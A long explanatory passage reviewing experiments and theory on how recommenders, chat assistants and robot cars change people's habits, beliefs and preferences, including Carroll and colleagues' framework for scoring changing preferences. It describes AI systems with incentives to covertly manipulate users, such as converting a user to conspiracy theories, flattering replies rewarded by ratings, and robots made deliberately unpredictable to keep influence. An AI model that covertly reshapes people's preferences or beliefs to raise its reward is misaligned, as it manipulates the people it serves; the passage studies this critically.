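The cleanest test would give people different histories with a machine and then put them in the same situation. In short sessions over several weeks, one group could meet a car that always yields, another a car that sometimes doesn't yield, and a third an ordinary human-driven car. Everyone would first practise in traffic to reduce differences in skill. At the end, all three groups would meet an identical car. If drivers' response rules don't change with experience, the groups should behave alike.

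A second final encounter, with a car that looks human-driven, would show whether people had learned something about one machine or changed how they drive in general. Repeating both encounters a month later would show whether the change lasts. In the truck study, differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main results, so the unit of analysis should be the person.

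A robotaxi company could run a similar trial on real roads by making its cars slightly more assertive, within safe limits, in randomly chosen districts for several months. Researchers would have to follow the same human drivers, with their consent, since a district's average could change just because different people were driving there. The most informative period would come after the company returned all its cars to their old settings. If drivers in the two sets of districts still behaved differently around identical cars, the earlier encounters would have changed them.

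## Do recommenders and chat assistants change what people want, or only what they do?

Google has already run a trial on search adverts like the one just described for robotaxis. Everyone ended up with the same system, and researchers looked for differences that earlier experience had left behind. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate those differences, however long it lasts, because the gap between the two groups combines how people react to the current system with what they have learned from using it.

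Suppose a search engine shows one group 2 adverts per page and another group 4, and both groups start out clicking on 5% of adverts. The first group makes 0.10 clicks per page and the second 0.20. After three months, people in the second group have learned to skip adverts and click on only 4% of them. They still make 0.16 clicks per page against the first group's 0.10, so the extra adverts seem worthwhile. But if the engine now shows both groups 2 adverts per page, the second group makes 0.08 clicks per page, a fifth fewer than the first, because seeing the extra adverts taught people to skip them.

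### Giving both groups the same system afterwards

Watching the second group's clicks decline from 0.20 to 0.16 is not enough to measure a learned effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that, at Google, seasons and software updates also change how people react to the adverts, and even a small change of this kind can swamp a learned effect. They found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

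The team changed the experiment so that both groups get the same system for a while after the treatment, in what it calls a *post-period*. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced before. The team also compares the groups on identical systems before the treatment, to check that they started out alike.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take months. Google also gives the new system each day to a fresh random set of users who normally have the old one, so that it can see the change as it happens. Fresh and long-term users then see the same adverts on the same day. In the invented example, the fresh users would make 0.20 clicks per page on the last day and the long-term users 0.16, whatever the season.

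Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. One learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Each change usually ran for about three months. If half of the shift in willingness to click took 30 days, a one-week test would show about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

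The effects were large enough that Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business. The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attributes the learning to the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on. Relevant adverts that led to good pages made people more likely to click later, and poor ones made them less likely.

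This is good evidence of long-term influence, but the users may have wanted the same things throughout. After seeing many useless adverts, they may have come to expect the next one to be useless too, which is a changed belief, or they may have stopped looking at the top of the page, which is a changed habit. The importance of advert quality fits a change in belief particularly well.

Other companies have studied slow changes of this kind. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time when they see different adverts. Facebook keeps a *holdout group* that receives none of the changes it tests, as Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Comparing this group with other users can show the cumulative effect of many changes. But the two groups use different systems,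 so without a post-period the comparison again mixes reaction and learning.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

Most field experiments on feeds are about politics, because researchers worry that engagement-driven ranking makes people more hostile to political opponents. Political scientists call this hostility *affective polarization*. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

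During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they report that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but they detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

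People in that experiment had already used the algorithm for a long time, so its influence might have lasted after it was switched off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who finished spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

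Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more. They also became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (*p* = 0.004) on an index of policy priorities and views on current news. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

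The asymmetry may be partly due to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. People who already had the algorithm still followed the same accounts after it was switched off, so they continued to see posts from many of the same people.

Gauthier and colleagues could check this because a browser extension recorded some participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, whether or not they were using them. The chronological feed shows everyone the latest posts from the accounts they follow. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had not. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

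This comparison resembles Google's post-period, but it also shows that people with the same ranking rule don't necessarily see the same feed. Posts from a followed account keep appearing until the user unfollows it, even if the user has lost interest. Part of the algorithm's lasting influence can therefore come from a user's settings, without any change in tastes or even habits.

Participants answered the final survey while they were still on their assigned feeds, so nobody knows how long the conservative shift would have lasted after a return to the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were also older, more educated and heavier users of X than those who had been using the algorithmic one. The asymmetry between the two directions of switching remained after adjustments for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality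 could still explain some of it.

### Changing which posts people see

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept the algorithm but used a browser extension to change the order of its posts during the 2024 US election season. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added more of them. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, then the extension altered them for seven, and participants took a survey the next day.

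People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

The treatment also changed how much anger and sadness people reported in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues take this to mean that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But the final survey asked how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media during the previous week, when the treatment was still running. People may have forgotten brief moments of anger. To tell whether the effect faded, researchers would need to ask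 the same question in the same way during the treatment and again some days after the feed returned to normal.

A much longer experiment suggests that a shift in warmth can last as long as the changed feed does. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative inserted news from reliable sources, and another favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion over insults and outrage. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election.

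The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, averaged over the five alternatives. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

The polarization result was only just significant (*p* < 0.05), and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and they were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes a false positive less likely.

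Stray and colleagues call the changes "sustainable" because a platform could run these algorithms indefinitely. But they took their last survey in the week before the January 2025 inauguration, and the treatment continued into February, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted after the treatment stopped.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the shortest exposure. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site that imitated YouTube, where the researchers controlled the recommendations. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered a survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers found no detectable polarizing effect from more partisan recommendations, but they measured only immediate effects.

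| Experiment | Time on the changed feed | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | People watched different videos | No detectable polarization | Straight afterwards |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | None detected | About 2 degrees of warmth towards the other party | The next day |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | About 7 weeks | More engagement | More conservative views, same polarization | Still on the assigned feed |
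| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | About 7 weeks | No significant change | None detected | Still on the assigned feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Several months | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Party gap about 1.5 degrees smaller | Still on the assigned feed |

Whether these attitudes count as preferences depends on the definition. Franklin and colleagues use a broad one, under which warmth towards a party is a preference because it is a form of liking. Policy priorities are also close to what a person wants. But a change in belief can change either of them. Someone who sees fewer furious posts may conclude that the other party's supporters are less hostile than they seemed, and so like them more.

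None of these experiments tested whether a feed had changed people's taste in content, the change recommender researchers worry about most. Testing this would have required showing everyone the same list of items at the end and comparing their choices. The accounts people chose to follow on X are the nearest substitute, but a user may follow an activist out of curiosity, approval or irritation.

### What the null results rule out

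Several careful teams looked for polarization and found little or none, which counts against some popular claims. If one evening of partisan recommendations usually radicalized viewers, an experiment with nearly 9,000 people should have shown it. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effects on partisanship on X precisely enough to make a large shift within seven weeks unlikely.

The experiment that moved hostile posts down the feed could easily have missed a small effect. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which implies a standard error of about 1 degree. An experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 1 degree about five times in six. US affective polarization has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, according to Stray and colleagues, so a feed could contribute a meaningful share of that rise without such an experiment detecting it.

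Some outcomes may also take longer to change than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. This is worth taking seriously because, in Google's curves, even the habit of clicking on adverts took months to settle.

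The experiments also often changed only a small part of what people saw. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while people mostly browse social media on phones. If desktop use made up a quarter of someone's time and the effect grew in proportion, changing the feed on every device would reduce the party gap by 6 degrees instead of 1.5. Nobody knows whether effects grow in proportion, and the first few minutes of milder content might produce most of the effect.

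Experiments on individual users also leave out effects that spread between users. Suppose an algorithm makes people angrier, and they pass the anger on to their friends in conversation. A user who switches to a chronological feed still has angry friends, as do the users in the control group. The difference between the two groups would understate what the algorithm does to society. Writers and politicians might also adapt their posts to a new algorithm if everyone had it, but they have no reason to do so for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect both mechanisms to increase the benefits of their alternative algorithms, although their experiment could not test this.

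A null result from a study with these weaknesses still isn't evidence of harm. The argument that recommenders reshape tastes for profit still relies heavily on simulations, in which researchers write the rule for how tastes change. The field experiments support the more modest conclusion that what a feed shows can slightly change people's political attitudes while they are using it, and can have a longer-lasting effect on which accounts they follow.

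### Four weeks with a chatbot

Chat assistants might influence people differently from recommenders, because they reply to one person and can discuss that person's problems. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

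On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues note.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might grow lonelier and spend more time with the chatbot, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

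Comparisons between the assigned conditions should be more reliable. With daily use held equal, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who used text, though these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

Holding daily use equal creates a problem, however, because the assigned condition affected how much people used the chatbot. People used text for 4.35 minutes a day on average and the expressive voice for 6.16. At five minutes a day, someone assigned to text was therefore a fairly heavy user for their group, while someone assigned to the expressive voice was a fairly light one. Comparing these two people undoes part of the randomisation, since they may differ in how much they want company. Comparing everyone assigned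 to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of use, would avoid this.

The emotional dependence measure, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it, comes closer to a preference than most outcomes in the feed experiments. The researchers first measured it after participants had used the chatbot for a week and last measured it in the fourth week, so they could have missed an early rise and a later fall. To find out whether the dependence lasts, they would have to ask again some weeks after the daily conversations ended.

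One experiment did look at behaviour after the AI was gone. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who thought their choices would help to train an AI refused unfair offers more often, even though it cost them money, and they kept doing so later, when no AI was involved.

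Chien-Ju Ho, one of the researchers, called the shift habitual. That is plausible, but the refusals alone can't show whether people had formed a habit or had come to care more about fairness. In either case, people's beliefs about the AI were enough to change their behavior, without any persuasion by the AI itself.

The same article describes a study in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of recorded talks and other audio from before and after ChatGPT appeared. Speakers had begun to use words typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often. This trend doesn't show how much each person's own use of AI contributed, because a speaker can pick up a word from a colleague who has never used a chatbot.

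### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than an experiment can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. An automated tool summarised the conversations without exposing individual users.

They looked for signs that an assistant might distort one of three things:

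- a person's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that strangers are persecuting them;
- a person's value judgements, for example by declaring that their partner is "toxic";
- a person's actions, for example by writing every message in a courtship.

This division is useful here because it separates what people think, value and do. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing likes and dislikes.

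Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Because people have so many conversations with AI assistants, a rare problem can still affect many people.

These figures describe the potential for harm, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and usually couldn't see what the user did next or believed a month later. A user may ask for a verdict on a friend, get one and ignore it. But a slow change spread over a hundred harmless-looking conversations would not show up in any one of them.

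A few users reported acting on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, which suggests that their beliefs had changed. Others reported sending messages the assistant had drafted and later regretting it, saying that the words weren't really theirs. Their regret suggests that the assistant had changed what they did but not what they wanted, because they could still recognise that the messages didn't fit them.

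Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher than usual share of thumbs-up ratings. Training an assistant on such ratings rewards it for producing more of these conversations, a problem that the flattering GPT-4o update also raised. A user who rates a reply straight away can't yet know whether they will regret following it.

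The share of risky conversations in this feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started submitting feedback, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal questions. The second would be a long-term change in behaviour, but researchers would have to follow the same users over time to establish it.

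### Separating preferences from habits and beliefs

A post-period can show that something about a person has changed, but researchers would need further tests to find out what. They could start by giving randomly chosen people different feeds for at least three months. They would then reset everyone's followed accounts and personalisation and show everyone the same lists of items, so that the old feeds couldn't affect what was on the lists.

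Suppose people who had a feed full of political outrage now pick outrage 40% of the time, and people who had a mixed feed pick it 30% of the time. The 10-point gap could come from habits, beliefs or preferences. Within each group, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the choice:

| How people choose | After the outrage feed | After the mixed feed | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
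| In the familiar app | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| From a plain menu where every choice takes equal effort | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| From the same menu, with accurate descriptions of each item | 34% | 30% | 4 points |

In this invented result, 4 points of the gap disappear when people leave the app where they formed their habits. Another 2 disappear when they know what each item contains and how reliable it is, which suggests they had held different beliefs about the items. The remaining 4 points are the best evidence of a changed preference.

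They are still not proof, because a strong habit might survive the move to a plain menu, and a description can't correct every belief. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, so the researchers would need some assumption about how people choose. They could rely less on that assumption by also asking people what they would like to see more of and whether they are glad to have their current tastes.

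The same approach would work for chat assistants, with a few changes. One group would have no assistant, and the researchers would set different daily limits for the others, so that heavy use no longer depended on who felt lonely. After three months, the researchers would take the assistant away and ask everyone to judge new dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend's mistake at work, with all the relevant facts in front of them. If the groups weighed loyalty and honesty differently, that would suggest their values had changed. If they judged alike but former users went straight back to the assistant when it became available again, the more likely explanation would be habit or a belief that the assistant is useful.

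Repeating the tests after one month and after six would show which changes last. To measure effects that spread between people, researchers could assign whole groups of friends to the same system.

The main obstacle is sample size. Stray and colleagues found a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, and a simple comparison needs roughly 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. About 6,000 per group would be enough if people's answers at the start and end correlated at 0.8. The independent field experiments on feeds described here each had between 1,256 and 9,386 participants across all groups. A large platform could easily find enough users, but Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation that companies rarely let outsiders study their systems because the results might damage the companies' reputations.

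## Which lasting changes are acceptable, and who judges

Even if a planner could predict exactly how its actions would change a person, someone would still have to specify which changes it should seek, allow or avoid. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing preferences with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests. If its training rewarded Alice's eventual satisfaction, it may also have eased her worries about her health in the meantime, so that she no longer minds eating badly.

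### A person whose standards can move

Carroll and colleagues propose a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary kind a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This changes the model in two ways:

- The rule for what happens next, *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), gives the probability of both the next situation *s*′ and the next cognitive state θ′, so the system's action *a* can change either.
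- Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the same event can be worth a lot to a person today and nothing to the same person next year.

Before a planner can add up the rewards, a designer has to decide which of the person's possible reward functions, θ, to score each step with. The choice matters whenever no single plan is best under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call this situation *normative ambiguity*.

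A designer who treats θ as one more fact about the situation, with a single reward function that takes it into account, does not necessarily avoid the decision. The most straightforward such function scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is one of the disputed answers.

### Four ways to score what happens to Bob

Their main example is a fuller version of Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, described earlier, that also scores the steps in which he sees no theory. While Bob is uninterested in conspiracy theories, he values a step without one at 10 and a step with one at −100. Once he believes in them, he values a step without one at −100 and a step with one at 100. He is a believer after any step that shows him a theory and uninterested after any step that doesn't.

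The table applies these payoffs to three steps and two plans:

| Preferences that score every step | Uninterested at first, never show | Uninterested at first, always show | Believer at first, never show | Believer at first, always show |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bob's initial ones | 30 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
| Those he has at each moment | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |
| His final ones | 30 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
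| Those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | −80 | −100 |

Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if he already believes, the system would gain by drawing him back in whenever he lost interest, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because a believer would ask for more of the same.

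Scoring each outcome by the preferences he holds at that moment favours converting him, because the high scores of the later theories offset the low score of the first. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The argument for using final preferences is that people often judge best in hindsight. But if only the last version of Bob counts, the system does best by making sure he ends up approving. Even over a single step, converting him scores 100 points, compared with 10 otherwise. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual training of chat assistants, in which people rate a reply after reading it. By then, flattery or an authoritative tone may have swayed them.

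The last row uses the natural-change baseline from the work on penalties. Without the system, Bob would stay uninterested if he started that way, and would lose interest after one step if he started as a believer. The best plan for a believer is therefore to show him one last theory and then stop, for a total of 120. This objective does not reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

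### The same numbers with a different story

The example of an AI trainer that can nudge a tired user, Diana, to exercise has the same payoffs as Bob's case. Many people would want the system to act here, but scoring by her initial preferences, or by those she would have had without the system, rules out the nudge. The other two objectives favor the nudge for the same reason they favor converting Bob. A formula that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't favor nudging Diana and also favor leaving Bob alone.

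One reply is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that an incomplete description is part of the problem, but they doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact in a setting as varied as social media.

A system that judges outcomes by someone's earlier preferences can also change those preferences for the worse. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so the system can get him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. This fully satisfies his original preferences, raising his reward under them from −1 to 0, but the new, anxious Charlie rates the same situation at −5.

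Clickbait causes a similar problem. A reader who still trusts a feed prefers clickbait to news, so a system that scores by the reader's initial preferences will keep serving clickbait long after the reader has lost patience with it. Scoring by the reader's preferences at each moment does better. The feed then shows news until the last step, when it switches to clickbait, like the car that pushed in once it had few encounters left.

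Carroll and colleagues also propose a unanimity rule called ParetoUD. The system may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. If a pupil would value speaking French both before and after learning it, the rule allows the lessons.

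The rule leaves Bob alone, but it also forbids nudging Diana, because she objects while she is tired. Frightening Charlie is acceptable under the rule. Each set of preferences comes with a fixed amount of anxiety, which cancels out when that set is used to compare two plans, so only the amount he drinks matters. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

They compare eight objectives, each of which either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable plan. They conclude that designers will have to trade these risks against each other, and that there may be no definitive standard for the best behaviour. Their examples are tiny and assume that the designer already knows every reward function. They point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of what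 people want. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Giving weight to earlier and later selves

Philosophers have faced the same choice in people's decisions about their own lives. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps him writing, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences. An assistant that scores each moment by his preferences at the time never encourages him to start. Choosing between these objectives partly means choosing whether a good life is one that fulfils the person's ambitions or one that feels good to live.

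Parfit also argued that nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular moment. Edna Ullmann-Margalit went further and questioned whether anyone can be rational about a decision that will change the basis on which they judge it.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of what the different selves value. In Bob's case, let *w* be the weight on the believer's preferences and 1 − *w* the weight on those of his uninterested self. The two options are then worth, per step:

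- show a theory: 100*w* − 100(1 − *w*);
- leave Bob alone: −100*w* + 10(1 − *w*).

Showing the theory scores higher if *w*, the weight given to the believer, is above about 0.35. The threshold is below one half because the choice makes a difference of 200 points to the believer and only 110 to his uninterested self.

This assumes that a point means the same to both selves. If the uninterested Bob had rated conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would be about 0.83. He might want to exaggerate like this to protect his future, but the believer could then raise his own numbers. Carroll and colleagues describe this escalation as a form of strategic voting that would never settle. They also warn that a person who revised the weights at every decision could make plans that contradict each other.

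### When influence becomes manipulation

A designer who can't say which changes are best might at least try to rule out manipulation. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition of it, but identify four factors that a definition might include:

- *incentive*: influencing the person raises the system's reward;
- *intent*: the system acts as though it had planned the influence to serve its objective, and does so reliably;
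- *covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- *harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

"Intent" here is not a claim about a machine's mind, and designers remain responsible for what their systems do. Manipulation is covert, unlike persuasion, which people know about and agree to, and coercion, which they know about but don't agree to. Coercion works by leaving people only one acceptable option.

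The merging car has both incentive and intent, because its planner chooses the merge for the braking it will cause. But a single merge is hardly covert, and a driver who brakes only to avoid a crash is closer to being coerced than manipulated. The car that waited six times and then pushed in is a better candidate for manipulation, because each wait could look like courtesy while also keeping the driver willing to yield. The harm might be a few lost seconds, or a habit of aggression that other road users have to deal with.

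A recommender raises the opposite difficulties. Its influence is often highly covert, because people know that a program chose their feed but not which changes in them would benefit the program. Asking people whether the feed changed them is unreliable, since the question itself may lead them to say yes. Intent is hard to establish because many recommenders have no explicit model of the user that a researcher could inspect. One possible test is to alter how recommendations affect users and see whether the system adapts in a way that keeps its influence.

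The factors can also conflict. The recommender that polarised users by accident had no incentive to change them, so a definition that requires an incentive would not count this as manipulation, even though the users might be worse off. A definition that leaves out intent would count a single random recommendation as manipulation if it happened to be covert, harmful and profitable. And some manipulation may do good. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, largely because people tend to leave defaults alone. So even a perfect detector of manipulation would not settle which changes to allow.

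### Keeping people unsure whether a robot will yield

Some robots keep their influence by making people unsure what the robots will do. In their 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the usual aim of robot design. They cite work by Dragan and colleagues on *legible* motion, which lets an observer quickly infer what a robot intends, but propose that a robot may instead mislead people so that they can't fully anticipate it.

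Defenders of influence argue that it can help everyone on the road. Sagheb and colleagues (2025) write that robots often need it to coordinate smoothly with people, and that a car that always yields may encourage aggressive driving. They also warn that uncontrolled influence will harm people. The 2022 paper gives the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit, and notes that human drivers naturally vary their timing and steering too.

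The car's reward in those experiments doesn't match this defence well. It rose as the human slowed down and had no term for the speed limit, so the car would gain as much by slowing a careful driver from 40 to 30 as by slowing a reckless one from 90 to 80. A reward for safer speeds would have to stop rising once the driver was within the limit.

Other drivers can lose time when they can't predict what a robot car will do. Suppose the car gives way at a junction half the time, and waiting for it delays a driver by 6 seconds. A driver who can predict what the car will do waits half the time and loses 3 seconds on average. A driver who can't, and won't risk a crash, waits every time and loses 6. The car then always goes first, even when it would have given way, because the driver fears a collision.

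People can't consent to or plan around a policy that designers hide from them. But a policy can be public even if each outcome is random. Train passengers know that inspectors make random checks, and can decide to buy a ticket. A fleet operator could publish how often its cars give way and promise that they will always try to avoid a crash.

That promise would undermine the belief-entropy method, which depends on people doubting whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions, though it might leave enough doubt for the method to work. Sagheb and colleagues showed participants how their unpredictable drone behaved before the study began, and the drone still kept its influence. This is weak evidence that the method can work with some disclosure.

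Robots can also be predictable without losing their influence. The punishing car at the one-lane bridge influenced drivers with a simple rule. A driver may resent the rule, but can at least understand it, avoid the penalty and complain to whoever runs the car.

### Values that change without the person noticing

People's values can also shift without anyone planning it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine this risk for people who use AI to help make decisions. They divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make sound decisions, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values are their own. Either can weaken in one area of life and stay intact elsewhere. For example, a doctor might absorb a diagnostic system's bias while her political views remain her own.

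They don't object to every loss of autonomy. A programmer may not mind losing the ability to write code unaided if the code written with an assistant is better. They worry more about changes in values, which are harder to notice and repair than a lost skill, which can sometimes return once the AI is gone.

In traditional accounts, authenticity depends on whether a person endorses their current values, a test Bob the believer could pass. Buijsman and colleagues favour a historical account, in which it also depends on how the person acquired those values. Their minimum condition is that the person could, in principle, become aware of a change, because otherwise the person can't judge whether it fits their central commitments.

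In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a language model biased towards one side. Those who used the model were more likely to support that side, both in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% noticed when it contradicted their view. In another study, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same errors when they classified a second set without it.

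These studies support the claim that people can absorb a system's bias without noticing. They are weaker evidence about values, because they measured an opinion on one topic and errors in one task, soon after people had used the AI. Buijsman and colleagues also cite Evans and Kasirzadeh's polarising recommender, but its users were simulated. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesise that many small shifts add up to inauthentic values, but nobody has yet followed people long enough to test this.

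A common reply is that preferences always come from a person's surroundings. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers shape them, usually without asking. If an outside origin made a value inauthentic, nobody would have authentic values. Carroll and colleagues (2023) also note that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

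The awareness condition partly survives this reply. Someone who grew up among football fans can work out where their love of the game came from and decide to keep it. Someone who uses a writing assistant may find it much harder to discover that its suggestions favored one side, hundreds of times over. But people also pick up many attitudes from their families without ever tracing them, so the condition doesn't clearly separate AI from other influences.

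Two other differences seem more useful. A system may earn reward from the change it causes, and a single system can push millions of people in the same direction. Investigators with access to the system could look for both without first deciding which of a person's values are authentic.

### Asking the person before and after

The person affected is the obvious judge, but their answer depends on when they are asked. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking users the advance question mentioned earlier, then asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Bob would refuse beforehand and approve afterwards, and so would Diana if asked while she was tired. Requiring approval both times is close to the unanimity rule, and it protects Bob and disadvantages Diana in the same way.

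Diana could do better by deciding on a day when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from a workout. She might authorise two nudges a week and review the arrangement every month. Alice tried roughly this with her assistant, and a waiting period before she could cancel her instruction would give her time to reconsider. But Bob may have no such neutral moment if each version of him rejects the other's judgement. A platform that profits from one answer has a conflict of interest if it chooses when to ask.

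Drivers who meet a robot car have even less say, because they are not its customers and can't opt out. Someone else has to set limits for them, most likely a traffic authority. It could, for instance, allow cars to discourage speeding but forbid rewarding them for slowing drivers who are already within the speed limit.
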